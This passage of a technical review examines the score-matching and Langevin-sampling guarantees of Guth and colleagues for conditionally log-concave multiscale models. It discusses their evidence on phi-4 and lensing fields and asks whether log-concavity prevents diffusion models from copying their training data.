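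Whether the condition holds also depends on the strength of the coupling. If the coefficient 3 is replaced by $c$, the lowest curvature is $2c-4$ for the difference given the sum and $c-4$ for one pixel given the other. For $c$ between 2 and 4, the condition therefore holds only after rotating the axes. For $c$ below 2, the coupling is too weak for any of the choices in the table to satisfy the condition.

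The example satisfies only half of the definition. Guth and colleagues require a finite upper bound $\beta$ on the curvature, but the example's curvature grows without limit because of the $t^4$ term. The curvature is at most 50 as long as both pixels stay between −2 and 2.

The definition does not help to find good axes, which Guth and colleagues call a major issue. For physical fields, they address this by separating high spatial frequencies from low ones.

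### From the loss to the error

Each factor needs a model. Dropping the index $j$, so that $x$ is the coarse part and $\bar x$ the detail, we can write it as

$$p_\theta(\bar x\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{-E_\theta(x,\bar x)}}{Z_\theta(x)} .$$

Maximum likelihood, the classical way to fit the parameters $\theta$, minimises the KL divergence directly. But it requires estimating how the normalising constant $Z_\theta$ changes with $\theta$, which takes new samples from the model throughout training. Score matching avoids this because $Z_\theta$ does not depend on $\bar x$ and so drops out of the gradient of the log-density with respect to $\bar x$.

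Guth and colleagues use the original form of score matching, which adds no noise. Its loss is

$$\ell(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\nabla_{\bar x}\log p(\bar x\,|\,x)+\nabla_{\bar x}E_\theta(x,\bar x)\bigr\|^2 .$$

This formula contains the target's unknown score, but integration by parts removes it. Up to a constant, the loss equals $\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac12\|\nabla_{\bar x}E_\theta\|^2-\Delta_{\bar x}E_\theta\bigr]$, where $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives. A developer can estimate this expectation by averaging the bracketed expression over the training examples.

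Now suppose that the model's energy has curvature at least $\alpha$ along $\bar x$ everywhere. The log-Sobolev inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\bar x\,|\,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\bar x\,|\,x)\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{\ell(\theta)}{\alpha}.$$

The bound is exact for two Gaussians with variance $1/\alpha$ whose means are a distance $\mu$ apart. Their scores differ by $\alpha\mu$ everywhere, so $\ell=\alpha^2\mu^2/2$, and the KL divergence is $\alpha\mu^2/2$. A large $\alpha$ therefore does not make the problem easy, since the loss from a given shift $\mu$ grows as $\alpha^2$.

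For well-separated peaks, the constant in the log-Sobolev inequality can be exponentially small, and Koehler and colleagues proved that this can make score matching much less accurate than maximum likelihood. Their density has the energy $(x^2-a^2)^2/8a^2$, with peaks at $\pm a$, and their model has an extra parameter that moves probability from one peak to the other. For some combination of the parameters, the variance of the score-matching estimate exceeds that of maximum likelihood by at least a constant times $e^{a^2/8}$. This exponential is about 1.6 for $a=2$ and about 270,000 for $a=10$.

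When Koehler and colleagues removed the extra parameter, score matching did nearly as well as maximum likelihood, although the peaks were just as far apart. Distance between peaks is therefore harmful only if the model can change their proportions, as a neural network can. The researchers also trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on two distant Gaussians. It learned the shapes of both peaks almost perfectly but got their proportions wrong. Overfitting cannot explain the error, because the network was trained on new samples at every step.

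As a workaround, *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) suggests sorting the data into clusters, fitting a model to each, and weighting the models by the number of examples in each cluster. The CSLC factorisation has a similar effect. In the two-pixel example, $p(s)$ gives the proportions of the two peaks, and a histogram can estimate it. Score matching has to learn only $p(\bar x\,|\,s)$, which has one peak.

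Diffusion models deal with the problem differently, by training at many noise levels. With enough noise the peaks overlap, and the score between them depends on their proportions. The title of *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) indicates that such models can recover the proportions accurately.

There is no general guarantee of this, however. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) warns that the weakness may persist, because the training loss also averages over noise levels at which the peaks are separate. According to *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026), Qin and Risteski proved a polynomial bound for a related loss in 2024, but only for Gaussian mixtures with known proportions.

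### The learning theorem

The loss $\ell$ is an average over the target distribution, and training uses only $n$ examples. Theorem 2.1 of Guth and colleagues bridges this gap for exponential families, in which the energy is a weighted sum of $m$ fixed statistics:

$$E_\theta(x,\bar x)=\theta^{\mathsf T}\Phi(x,\bar x).$$

The training loss is then quadratic in $\theta$, and its minimiser has a closed form:

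$$\hat\theta=\hat H^{-1}\hat g,\qquad \hat H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_{\bar x}\Phi\,\nabla_{\bar x}\Phi^{\mathsf T},\qquad \hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_{\bar x}\Phi,$$

with the derivatives of $\Phi$ evaluated at example $i$. Training amounts to solving $m$ linear equations, so there is no stopping time or learning rate to choose.

In the simplest case, $\bar x$ is one number and the only statistic is $\bar x^2/2$. Its first derivative is $\bar x$ and its second is 1, so $\hat\theta$ is one divided by the average of $\bar x^2$. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate for a Gaussian with mean zero. For the two-pixel example, the three statistics $\bar x^2$, $s^2\bar x^2$ and $\bar x^4$ are enough. As the amount of data grows, their weights approach the true values 1, 3 and ½.

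Let $\theta^*$ be the best parameters, those that minimise $\ell$ itself, and let $H$ be the value of $\hat H$ averaged over the target distribution. The theorem has these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n>m$ | there are more examples than parameters |
| The energy with weights $\theta^*$ has curvature at least $\alpha>0$ everywhere | the best model in the family is itself strongly log-concave |
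| All eigenvalues of $H$ are at least $\eta>0$ | no change of the weights leaves the score almost unchanged |
| Moment condition | the first and second derivatives of the statistics never exceed a fixed multiple of their typical size |
| Anti-concentration | no weighted sum of the gradients is close to zero too often |
| Each statistic has a gradient that changes at a bounded rate | the statistics are smooth |

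Two conclusions follow. The learned model is strongly log-concave with a constant $\hat\alpha$ whose expected value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\alpha]\;\ge\;\alpha-O\!\left(\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac mn}\right).$$

And with probability at least $1-\exp\{-O(n\log(tn/\sqrt m))\}$, the KL error is at most

$$\frac{\ell(\theta^*)}{\alpha}(1+t),$$

for any $t$ much smaller than $\sqrt m\,\ell(\theta^*)$.

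The second conclusion depends on the first because the log-Sobolev step uses the curvature of the trained model. With 100 parameters, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers $\sqrt{m/n}$ from 0.32 to 0.03. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so a developer cannot use it to determine how many examples are enough. If $\alpha$ is small or $H$ is nearly singular, the lower bound on $\hat\alpha$ may be negative, and the learned model might not be log-concave.

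More data cannot lower the bound in the second conclusion below a certain level. If the chosen statistics describe the target poorly, $\ell(\theta^*)$ is large, and so is the bound. If they describe it perfectly, $\ell(\theta^*)$ is zero and no positive $t$ is allowed, so the conclusion guarantees nothing. An intermediate result in the proof is more useful in that case. It bounds the expected loss by $\ell(\theta^*)$ plus a term of order $m/n$, with a factor that depends on $H$.

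Koehler and colleagues found that score matching needs the smoothness condition. They fitted the energy $\theta_0x^2/2+\theta_1\sin(\omega x)$, with both true weights equal to 1. The sine term changes the density by a factor of at most 7.4, so there are no deep valleys between peaks. With 100,000 samples, maximum likelihood estimated $\theta_1$ accurately for every $\omega$ they tried, while score matching became steadily less accurate as $\omega$ grew.

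The proof needs more data than the theorem states. Guth and colleagues rely on a result that requires $m/n\le\nu/6$, where $\nu$ is a constant between 0 and 1 from the anti-concentration condition. This means at least six examples per parameter, and more if $\nu$ is small. The proof also drops a term of order $m^3/n^2$ next to one of order $1/n$, which is justified only when $n$ is large compared with $m^3$. The rates therefore apply when $m$ stays fixed and $n$ grows, and we can infer little from them about the case where $n$ only slightly exceeds $m$.

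Read literally, the moment condition excludes even the one-parameter Gaussian, because the gradient of its statistic is $\bar x$, which is unbounded. The gradient of any strongly log-concave energy is also unbounded, since it grows at least in proportion to the distance from the minimum. The condition can therefore hold only for data within a bounded range, such as pixel values with a fixed maximum. This looks like a limitation of the proof rather than the method, since one divided by the average of $\bar x^2$ is a good estimate for Gaussian data.

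### The Langevin sampler

After fitting the factors, one still has to sample from them. Guth and colleagues use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which moves a point in small random steps. From the current detail $\bar x$, it proposes

$$y=\bar x-\delta\,\nabla_{\bar x}E_\theta(x,\bar x)+\sqrt{2\delta}\;\xi,$$

where $\delta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. This resembles a step of the reverse process in a diffusion model, except that the energy stays the same throughout instead of changing with the noise level.

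If the algorithm accepted every proposal, its samples would have a slightly wrong distribution. For the Gaussian energy $\alpha\bar x^2/2$, their variance would settle at $1/\bigl(\alpha(1-\delta\alpha/2)\bigr)$ instead of $1/\alpha$, which is a third too large when $\delta\alpha=0.5$. The Metropolis correction removes this bias by accepting the proposal only with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{e^{-E_\theta(x,y)}\,Q(y\to\bar x)}{e^{-E_\theta(x,\bar x)}\,Q(\bar x\to y)}\right),$$

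where $Q(a\to b)$ is the probability density of proposing $b$ from $a$. After a rejection, the point stays where it is for that step. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, but the algorithm needs the energy as well as its gradient. An exponential family supplies both, whereas most diffusion networks output only the score.

The number of steps depends on the condition number $\kappa=\beta/\alpha$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Uncorrected steps overshoot in the steepest direction if the step size $\delta$ exceeds $2/\beta$. When $\delta$ is kept below this limit, each step in the flattest direction covers only a fraction of order $\alpha/\beta$ of the distance to the minimum, so the algorithm needs at least on the order of $\kappa$ steps.

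For a detail with $\bar d$ coefficients, Proposition 2.2 of Guth and colleagues states that after $N$ steps of MALA the KL error from sampling is at most

$$\exp\left(-O\left(\sqrt{\frac{N}{\kappa\sqrt{\bar d}}}\right)\right).$$

The required number of steps thus grows like $\kappa\sqrt{\bar d}$ and depends only logarithmically on the accuracy. A density with well-separated peaks can require exponentially many steps, because the sampler rarely crosses the low-density region between them.

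The proposition cites a theorem from *Faster high-accuracy log-concave sampling via algorithmic warm starts* (Altschuler and Chewi, 2023), but that theorem concerns a more elaborate algorithm than MALA. MALA achieves the rate $\kappa\sqrt{\bar d}$ only from a warm start, meaning a starting distribution that is fairly close to the target in a strict sense. The starting distribution must put very little probability wherever the target puts almost none, because in some of those regions MALA rejects nearly all large steps and gets stuck.

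Altschuler and Chewi produce the warm start with a second algorithm, underdamped Langevin, in which the point has a velocity as well as a position. They then use a third, the proximal sampler, to improve the dependence on $\kappa$. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) still gives the same basic method, a warm start from underdamped Langevin followed by MALA.

The pseudocode of Guth and colleagues runs MALA alone, starting from $\bar x=0$, and their experiments start from white noise. The proven rate for plain MALA from a suitable Gaussian start is $\kappa\bar d$. With the 12,288 finest coefficients of the wavelet example, this is about 111 times $\kappa\sqrt{\bar d}$. The theorem of Altschuler and Chewi also contains the fourth power of a logarithm, which would put a fourth root in the exponent where Guth and colleagues have a square root. Sampling error still becomes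 arbitrarily small with enough steps, but the proposition underestimates how many are needed.

Guth and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also fits this framework if its noisy intermediate versions count as extra variables. Each slightly cleaner version is approximately Gaussian given the noisier one. *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions* (Wainwright, 2025) makes this precise. If $U$ is the cleaner version and $V=aU+bW$ is the noisier one, where $W$ is standard Gaussian noise, then conditioning on $V$ adds $a^2/b^2$ to the curvature of the energy of $U$. A small enough $b$ makes the total positive everywhere, provided that the original curvature has a lower bound.

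In the two-pixel example, the curvature of the full energy never falls below −4. With $a^2=1-b^2$, as in the usual noising process, any $b^2$ below 0.2 therefore makes the conditional strongly log-concave, without any choice of axes. However, this approach requires the score at every noise level. Given exact scores, Wainwright proves that sampling from a strongly log-concave target reduces to at most $2+\log_2\kappa$ sampling problems, each with a condition number of at most 2. For $\kappa=1{,}000$, that is at most 11 problems. Targets with several peaks also reduce to problems of this kind, and the number of problems depends on how the curvature varies along the noising path.

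### The total error

Proposition 2.1 combines the learning and sampling errors. Let $\epsilon^L_J$ be the KL error from learning the coarse factor and $\bar\epsilon^L_j$ the error from learning detail $j$, and let $\epsilon^S_J$ and $\bar\epsilon^S_j$ be the corresponding sampling errors. The total variation between the distribution $\hat p$ of the generated samples and the target $p$ then satisfies

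$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p,p)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon^L_J+\sum_{j=1}^J\bar\epsilon^L_j}\;+\;\sqrt{\epsilon^S_J+\sum_{j=1}^J\bar\epsilon^S_j}\right).$$

KL divergences add up over the factors of a product, so the first sum is the divergence of the target from the learned model, and the second is the divergence of the generated samples from the learned model. The inequality between total variation and KL converts each sum into a bound on a total variation distance. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the target and the generated samples is at most the sum of these two distances.

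Suppose the wavelet example has a learning error of 0.001 and a sampling error of 0.0001 in each of its eight factors. The total variation is at most 0.083. With a learning error of 0.01 per factor, learning alone contributes 0.2 to the bound. With 0.25 per factor, the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

KL errors also add up over coefficients, so a small total error is hard to achieve in high dimensions. If the 12,288 finest coefficients were independent, keeping the KL error for that factor to 0.001 would require an average error of less than one ten-millionth per coefficient.

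The learning and sampling theorems cover only the details. Guth and colleagues assume that any standard method can model and sample the coarse part with small error, which is reasonable when the coarse part is a single number. If the coarse part were high-dimensional and still had several peaks, the original difficulty would remain.

None of the theorems or propositions mentions copying. The sentence about diverse samples without memorisation appears without proof in the paper's closing discussion. Any guarantee against copying would have to follow from the bound on total variation or from the restrictions on the learned model.

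## Conditional log-concavity in physical fields

To apply the bounds on learning and sampling, one must first find axes along which the details are strongly log-concave. In the two-pixel example, these axes were the sum and difference of the pixels. For many physical fields, the corresponding choice is to separate low spatial frequencies (broad structures) from high ones (fine detail).

### Why high frequencies can be log-concave

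Guth and colleagues consider fields whose energy has the form

$$E(x)=\tfrac12\,x^{\mathsf T}Kx+\sum_i v(x[i]),$$

where $x[i]$ is the value at pixel $i$. The quadratic term couples pairs of pixels, with a strength that depends only on their relative position. The potential $v$ acts on each pixel separately and may have several valleys. The curvature of the energy is the sum of the two contributions:

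$$\nabla^2E(x)=K+\mathrm{diag}\bigl(v''(x[i])\bigr).$$

Because the coupling is the same everywhere in the field, the eigenvectors of $K$ are waves. Let $\hat K(\omega)$ be the eigenvalue for a wave of frequency $\omega$. In many physical systems, differences between neighbouring values raise the energy. These differences are larger in high-frequency waves, so $\hat K(\omega)$ grows with frequency. The potential can contribute negative curvature, but if $v''$ never falls below some $-\gamma$, the coupling outweighs it at high enough frequencies.

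Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. Suppose that $\hat K(\omega)=\lambda|\omega|^\eta$ with $\lambda$ and $\eta$ positive, and that $-\gamma\le v''\le\delta$ for positive constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$. If the finest detail $\bar x_1$ contains only frequencies of at least $|\omega_0|$, where

$$|\omega_0|>\left(\frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\right)^{1/\eta},$$

then $p(\bar x_1|x_1)$ is strongly log-concave for every coarse part $x_1$. The proof also gives the constants, $\alpha=\lambda|\omega_0|^\eta-\gamma$ and $\beta=\lambda\Omega^\eta+\delta$, where $\Omega$ is the highest frequency in the detail. With $\lambda=1$, $\eta=2$ and $\gamma=4$, for example, the threshold frequency is 2, and a detail that starts at 2.5 has $\alpha=2.25$.

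The proposition covers only the finest detail. The next detail belongs to the coarser field $x_1$, whose energy comes from averaging over all finer detail and may not have the same form. Guth and colleagues rely on the renormalisation group, the physicists' method for calculating how a system's energy changes when its fine detail is blurred. Many physical fields have similar statistics at different scales, so the energy of the blurred field has the same form with new parameters, and the argument can be repeated at the next coarser scale. They expect the principle to extend to other potentials with bounded curvature, with the principal axes of $K$ in place of frequencies.

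### Cutting frequencies into narrow bands

Each step of an ordinary wavelet transform removes one octave, the frequencies between half the maximum and the maximum along either axis. In two dimensions, this band is a square ring that contains three quarters of the coefficients. If the threshold frequency lies inside the ring, the lower-frequency waves in the ring may have negative curvature.

Wavelet packets split the ring into thinner ones. The ordinary transform produces three detail images per octave, one for each combination of low-pass and high-pass filters with at least one high-pass. A packet transform applies the same filters to these images again, which gives twelve sub-bands, seven in an outer ring and five in an inner one. Each ring, now half an octave wide, becomes a separate detail with its own factor in the model. Further splits give rings a quarter of an octave wide, and so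 on. The coupling also varies less within a thin ring, which lowers the condition number $\kappa$ and speeds up sampling.

In exchange, the model has more factors and its coefficients are less local. Halving the frequency width doubles the width of the image region that each coefficient depends on.

### A lattice model of a magnet

The φ⁴ field is a standard model of ferromagnetism. Each site of a square lattice carries a number whose sign gives the direction of magnetisation. The potential at each site is $v(t)=t^4-(1+2b)t^2$, where $b$ is the inverse temperature, and it has minima near 1 and −1. The coupling penalises differences between neighbouring sites with strength $b$. The field is disordered below the critical value $b\approx0.68$, with correlations only over short distances, while above it most sites have the same sign. At the critical value, clusters of sites with the same sign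 occur at every size.

Guth and colleagues trained on 10,000 fields of 128 × 128 sites at each of the inverse temperatures 0.50, 0.68 and 0.76. At 0.76, they generated only fields with a positive mean, which removes one of the two peaks of the full density.

For this model, the proposition's guarantee depends on $b$. The curvature of $v$ is lowest at $t=0$, where it is $-(2+4b)$. The coupling's largest eigenvalue is $8b$, which occurs for a checkerboard pattern. The coupling therefore outweighs the potential at some frequency only if $8b > 2+4b$, which means $b$ must exceed ½.

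| Inverse temperature | Lowest curvature of the potential | Highest curvature from the coupling | Share of frequencies at which the coupling always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −4.00 | 4.00 | none |
| 0.68 | −4.72 | 5.44 | 9% |
| 0.76 | −5.04 | 6.08 | 12% |

The rings used in practice contain many more frequencies than this. The outermost half-octave ring holds 44% of all frequencies, and any outermost ring, however thin, includes the pattern of alternating positive and negative columns. At the critical point, the coupling contributes only 2.72 for that pattern, so the curvature along it around a field of zeros is −2.0. These rings therefore don't strictly satisfy the definition, which requires positive curvature for every coarse part, including one that is zero everywhere. But such a coarse part is extremely unlikely. Most sites have values near 1 or −1, where the potential itself has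 positive curvature.

Guth and colleagues tested numerically whether the property holds for likely fields. They took typical coarse parts, set the detail to zero, where they expected the lowest curvature, and computed the eigenvalues of the fitted energy's Hessian. As the rings became thinner, the eigenvalues moved closer together and the smallest ones rose until they were positive. Lempereur and Mallat (2024), in *Hierarchic Flows to Estimate and Sample High-dimensional Probabilities*, likewise report that ordinary wavelets leave some negative curvature and that packets can remove it "almost everywhere". The critical φ⁴ field therefore has the lower curvature bound for typical coarse parts, but it has no finite upper bound because of the $t^4$ term, as in the two-pixel example.

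### Fast sampling without log-concavity

Sampling the whole φ⁴ field at once is slow at the critical point, because small local changes take a long time to rearrange large clusters. The number of steps needed for a nearly independent field grows like $d^{1.0}$, where $d$ is the number of sites. Guth and colleagues measured growth of about $d^{0.35}$ with the packet factorisation. Going from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 sites thus multiplies the number of steps by 16 for direct sampling but only by about 2.6 for the factorised model. Each factor took between 20 and 400 steps.

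Training was also faster with score matching. Marchand, Ozawa and colleagues (2022) introduced the factorisation across scales in *Wavelet Conditional Renormalization Group*, but they fitted it by maximum likelihood and generated only 32 × 32 fields. For 64 × 64 fields, maximum likelihood takes hours on a CPU, while score matching takes seconds on a GPU.

Log-concavity is probably not responsible for the fast sampling. Lempereur and Mallat used ordinary wavelets, which leave some negative curvature, yet the sampling time for the critical φ⁴ field did not grow with its size. They conjecture that the log-Sobolev constants of the factors stay within fixed bounds for fields of any size, but nobody has proved this.

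Their most accurate model used Haar wavelets, which compare adjacent pixels and separate frequencies less well than the other two kinds tested. The potential acts on single pixels, and a coefficient that sums many pixels is nearly Gaussian, so its distribution barely shows the potential's two valleys. The valleys then appear only in relations among many coefficients, which are hard to estimate. Wide filters can therefore make each factor look more convex and the fitted model less accurate.

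### Maps of gravitational lensing

Mass bends the light that passes near it, and a weak-lensing convergence map records this effect across a patch of sky. Guth and colleagues used about 4,000 simulated maps of 128 × 128 pixels, made to resemble future data from the Euclid space telescope. They averaged larger maps down to a lower resolution and cut out random patches. Nobody knows the exact energy of such maps, so the proposition does not apply directly, and the evidence comes from the fitted model.

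Before training, they subtracted the lowest pixel value in the dataset from every pixel and took the square root. They also left out images with pixels above a cutoff, which made up less than 1% of the dataset. These steps shorten the long tail of high values that lensing peaks produce. After sampling, they reversed the transformation.

Taking the square root of a variable can make its distribution log-concave. Suppose $y$ is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. Its energy is $y^2/2$, with curvature 1 everywhere. Its square $u=y^2$ has energy $u/2+\tfrac12\log u$, whose curvature $-1/(2u^2)$ is negative everywhere. The result for the transformed maps therefore does not establish log-concavity for the original maps, and it gives no information about the most extreme peaks.

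At every scale, the potentials that Guth and colleagues plotted were convex, and they conclude that the lensing model has the property. But each plotted potential includes the coupling averaged over all frequencies in the ring:

$$v^0(t)=v(t)+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K)}{2d}\,t^2 .$$

If $v^0$ is convex, the average coupling outweighs the potential. The slowest waves in the ring have weaker coupling than average, so their curvature could still be negative. For the φ⁴ field, Guth and colleagues also published the distribution of eigenvalues, which would reveal any negative curvature, but for the lensing maps they show only the averaged potentials. The evidence is therefore weaker for the maps, although the finding is more surprising there because nobody built these data from an energy with the right form.

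### Few parameters and weak tests

The models are small, with up to 100 weights in each sub-band to describe the coupling, one for each kind of product of two coefficients. The second coefficient can have any of 25 positions relative to the first, lie in the same sub-band or the next, and belong to the same scale or the next, which gives 25 × 2 × 2 combinations. The potential adds one weight for each of $N$ bump-shaped functions that together cover the range of pixel values, but Guth and colleagues do not state $N$.

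The outermost half-octave ring has seven sub-bands, so its factor has at most $700+N$ weights. The actual number is probably much lower. In a similar model by Lempereur and Mallat, the potential uses 40 functions, and the model has about 300 parameters across all scales.

| | φ⁴, each temperature | Weak lensing |
|---|---|---|
| Training fields | 10,000 | about 4,000 |
| Pixel values in the training set | 164 million | about 66 million |
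| Training fields per weight, with 700 weights | 14 | about 6 |

One training field contributes 7,168 coefficients to this ring, about ten times the number of coupling weights. However, the sample size in the learning theorem is the number of whole fields, and the proof requires at least six fields per parameter. The lensing data would not meet this requirement if the model had the maximum of 700 coupling weights plus those of the potential. This may not matter much in practice, because each statistic is an average over all positions in a field, so a single field provides many partly independent observations.

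Guth and colleagues judged the samples by comparing their power spectra and histograms of pixel values with those of the training data, and by looking at the images. The agreement was close for both kinds of field. They do not report searching for the training field nearest each sample, or any other test for copies. Histograms and spectra cannot reveal copying, and Pan and Kern's network, which copied its training data, passed both checks.

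The agreement is also not fully independent evidence of fidelity, because Guth and colleagues used the match of histograms and power spectra to decide when to stop the sampler. They had a good reason to choose these two statistics for φ⁴, since together they completely determine the density, but only among densities whose energy consists of a quadratic coupling and one potential shared by all pixels.

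The true energy of the φ⁴ field is known, which allows a stronger test. Lempereur and Mallat reconstructed the energy at the critical point from their fitted factors and accurately recovered both the double-well potential and the coupling. This is evidence that the method is accurate for φ⁴ fields, but it does not show the same for lensing maps.

### Filaments and turbulence

Lempereur and Mallat also tried fields with more geometric structure. One dataset consisted of slices through simulated dark matter, which gathers in filaments, on a logarithmic scale. The other showed vorticity, the local rate of rotation, in two-dimensional turbulence. Models with one potential per scale reproduced the histograms and power spectra of both but not their geometric structures. A model that does not copy can therefore match these statistics and still have serious errors.

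A richer model with about 2,500 parameters did much better. It includes statistics that link the sizes of wavelet coefficients across scales, because a filament or the edge of an eddy produces large coefficients at the same place on several scales. The model reproduced the visual texture of both kinds of field and most of the statistics tested, but not the sixth-order differences between pixels in the dark-matter images.

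But the sampling time now grew with the size of the field, and thinner frequency bands helped only slightly. If the factors were strongly log-concave with the same condition number at all sizes, the sampling time should have stayed bounded, as it did for φ⁴. Lempereur and Mallat attribute the growth to non-Gaussian fluctuations whose strength changes with scale differently from the variance, so rescaling each coefficient by its standard deviation cannot compensate for them. The sampling time is only indirect evidence about the curvature, which they did not report for these fields. At any fixed size, the factors could still be log-concave with a large condition number.

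There is more direct evidence of failure for turbulence. Estimation errors could make the sampler diverge at the finest scale, and Lempereur and Mallat had to add a small fourth-power term to the energy to confine the sampler. A strongly convex energy rises in every direction, so it would confine a sampler with small enough steps without the added term. The fitted energy was therefore probably not strongly convex in the cases where the sampler diverged, but this doesn't show whether the target's energy is.

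Three-dimensional turbulence is likely to be harder still. In *Generative AI in Turbulence*, Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026) describe it as qualitatively different from many two-dimensional flows, with rough velocity fields and frequent extreme events. They say that realistic appearance and matching spectra are not enough to validate any generative model of turbulence, and call for tests of the distribution's tails, of differences between points at many separations, and of sample diversity.

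### Natural images and data without translation symmetry

Guth and colleagues leave open whether natural images are conditionally log-concave. The success of coarse-to-fine models on photographs and faces, which *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts, is weak evidence that they are. The survey attributes the speed of one such model to rescaling the wavelet coefficients so that their variances are similar at every scale, which can speed up sampling whether or not the density is log-concave.

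The distribution of fine detail in images gives some reason to doubt conditional log-concavity. *Multi-scale Generative Modeling for Fast Sampling* (2024) reports that most fine wavelet coefficients in face photographs are close to zero and a few are large, and argues that they remain far from Gaussian even when the coarse image is given. *Multi-scale Conditional Generative Modeling for Microscopic Image Restoration* (2024) describes the same pattern of sharp peaks and heavy tails. A strongly log-concave density cannot have tails heavier than a Gaussian's.

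Still, heavy tails over a collection of images do not rule out conditional log-concavity. The coarse image may show roughly where the edges are. Suppose that, given the coarse image, a fine coefficient is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 in smooth areas and 5 near edges. The distribution of coefficients over the whole image then has a sharp peak and heavy tails, yet each conditional density is strongly log-concave. The constants are poor, with $\alpha=0.04$ and $\beta=100$, so the condition number is 2,500. Settling the question for real images would require estimating the curvature of the conditional density itself.

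The small number of parameters in these models depends on translation symmetry. The φ⁴, lensing, dark-matter and turbulence fields all have the same statistics at every position, so a model can average each statistic over the whole field and give it a single weight. In a set of aligned portraits, the eyes are always in about the same place, and averaging over positions would discard that information. Separate weights for every position would preserve it, but could multiply the number of parameters by several thousand. Conditional log-concavity does not require translation symmetry, since the two-pixel argument also works with a different potential for each pixel.

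## Which part of the condition rules out copying

The models of Guth and colleagues differ from an ordinary diffusion model in several ways. The density of each detail given the coarser part is strongly log-concave, its energy has limited curvature, it has few parameters, and theorems bound its error. Guth and colleagues credit the log-concavity with preventing copying, but any of the other properties could be responsible. To test each property, one can ask whether a model could have it and still copy.

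### Log-concave data

Log-concavity of the data distribution does not by itself prevent copying. Sampling with the empirical score reproduces the training examples even when the target is a standard Gaussian, and Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues found that long training ends in copying for targets that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality. This seems to contradict several theorems showing that diffusion models converge to a log-concave target.

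Gao, Nguyen and Zhu (2023), in *Wasserstein Convergence Guarantees for a General Class of Score-Based Generative Models*, proved one of them, measuring error by the 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$. This is the root-mean-square distance between the samples of two distributions when they are paired to make that distance as small as possible. For a smooth, strongly log-concave target, their bound on $W_2$ is the sum of the errors from starting in pure noise, taking finite steps, and using a learned score. Log-concavity makes two reverse paths with the same fresh noise move closer together, so early errors shrink during sampling instead of building up. With the usual noising processes, reaching a distance $w$ takes on the order of $d/w^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

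Gao and colleagues assume that the learned score is close to the true one at every point the sampler visits, and their theorem does not cover how to obtain such a score. A model that copies violates this assumption badly. Suppose the training set is 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions. By $t=0.1$, a sampler using the empirical score has long since settled on one example $x_i$, and its position is $x=e^{-t}x_i+\sigma_t z$. The empirical score there is $-z/\sigma_t$, and the true score is $-x$. The root-mean-square difference is $e^{-t}\sqrt d/\sigma_t$, or about 21, which is about twice the typical length of the true score itself.

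*Beyond Log-Concavity and Score Regularity* (Gentiloni-Silveri and Ocello, 2025) gives an example where the assumption holds. The target is a Gaussian with identity covariance, and the network has to learn only its mean. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the average of the examples differs from the true mean by about $\sqrt{d/n}=0.1$, so the error in the score at $t=0.1$ is about 0.09 instead of 21. The target and the amount of data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the restriction on the network.

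Gentiloni-Silveri and Ocello also relax the condition on the data to weak log-concavity. The energy may curve downwards over short distances as long as its average curvature between distant points is positive. Their bound is

$$W_2 \;\le\; C\Bigl(e^{-T}W_0 + M\,T + \sqrt h\,\bigl(\sqrt d+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\bigr)\,T\Bigr),$$

where $W_0$ is the distance from the target to a standard Gaussian, $h$ is the step size, and $M$ is the error in the score, which they assume to be small. Bruno and Sabanis (2025), in *Wasserstein Convergence of Score-based Generative Models under Semiconvexity and Discontinuous Gradients*, allow energies with kinks and double wells. They too assume an accurate score. They also assume that the fitted parameters are close to those that minimise the loss averaged over the target, whereas an actual training run averages over $n$ examples.

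*Enhanced convergence guarantees of score-based generative models* (Zhang, Pang and Wang, October 2026) reduced the number of steps under weak log-concavity from order $d/w^2$ to order $\sqrt d/w$. For $d=100$ and $w=0.1$, the number falls from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result still assumes an accurate score.

Weak log-concavity cannot rule out copying by itself, because a memorised training set satisfies it. Gentiloni-Silveri and Ocello prove that every mixture of Gaussians with equal variances is weakly log-concave, and a training set with a little Gaussian noise added is such a mixture. If this mixture is the target, the accurate score is the empirical one, and the theorem guarantees convergence to blurred training examples. The constant $C$ would be enormous, though, because it grows exponentially with the parameters of the mixture.

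### An accurate score and blurred training points

Li, Chen and Li (2024) argue in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* that even an accurate score does not prevent copying. They run a sampler with the empirical score and stop it at a small time $\delta$. Each sample is a training point scaled by $e^{-\delta}$, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\gamma=\sqrt{1-e^{-2\delta}}$. They also prove that with enough training examples, the empirical score is close to the true score at every noise level the sampler uses, so the same model would have an accurate score and still return only blurred training points.

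The number of examples they need for Gaussian data is of order

$$\frac{d}{\tau\,\varepsilon_{\text{score}}^2\,(2\delta)^{(d+4)/2}},$$

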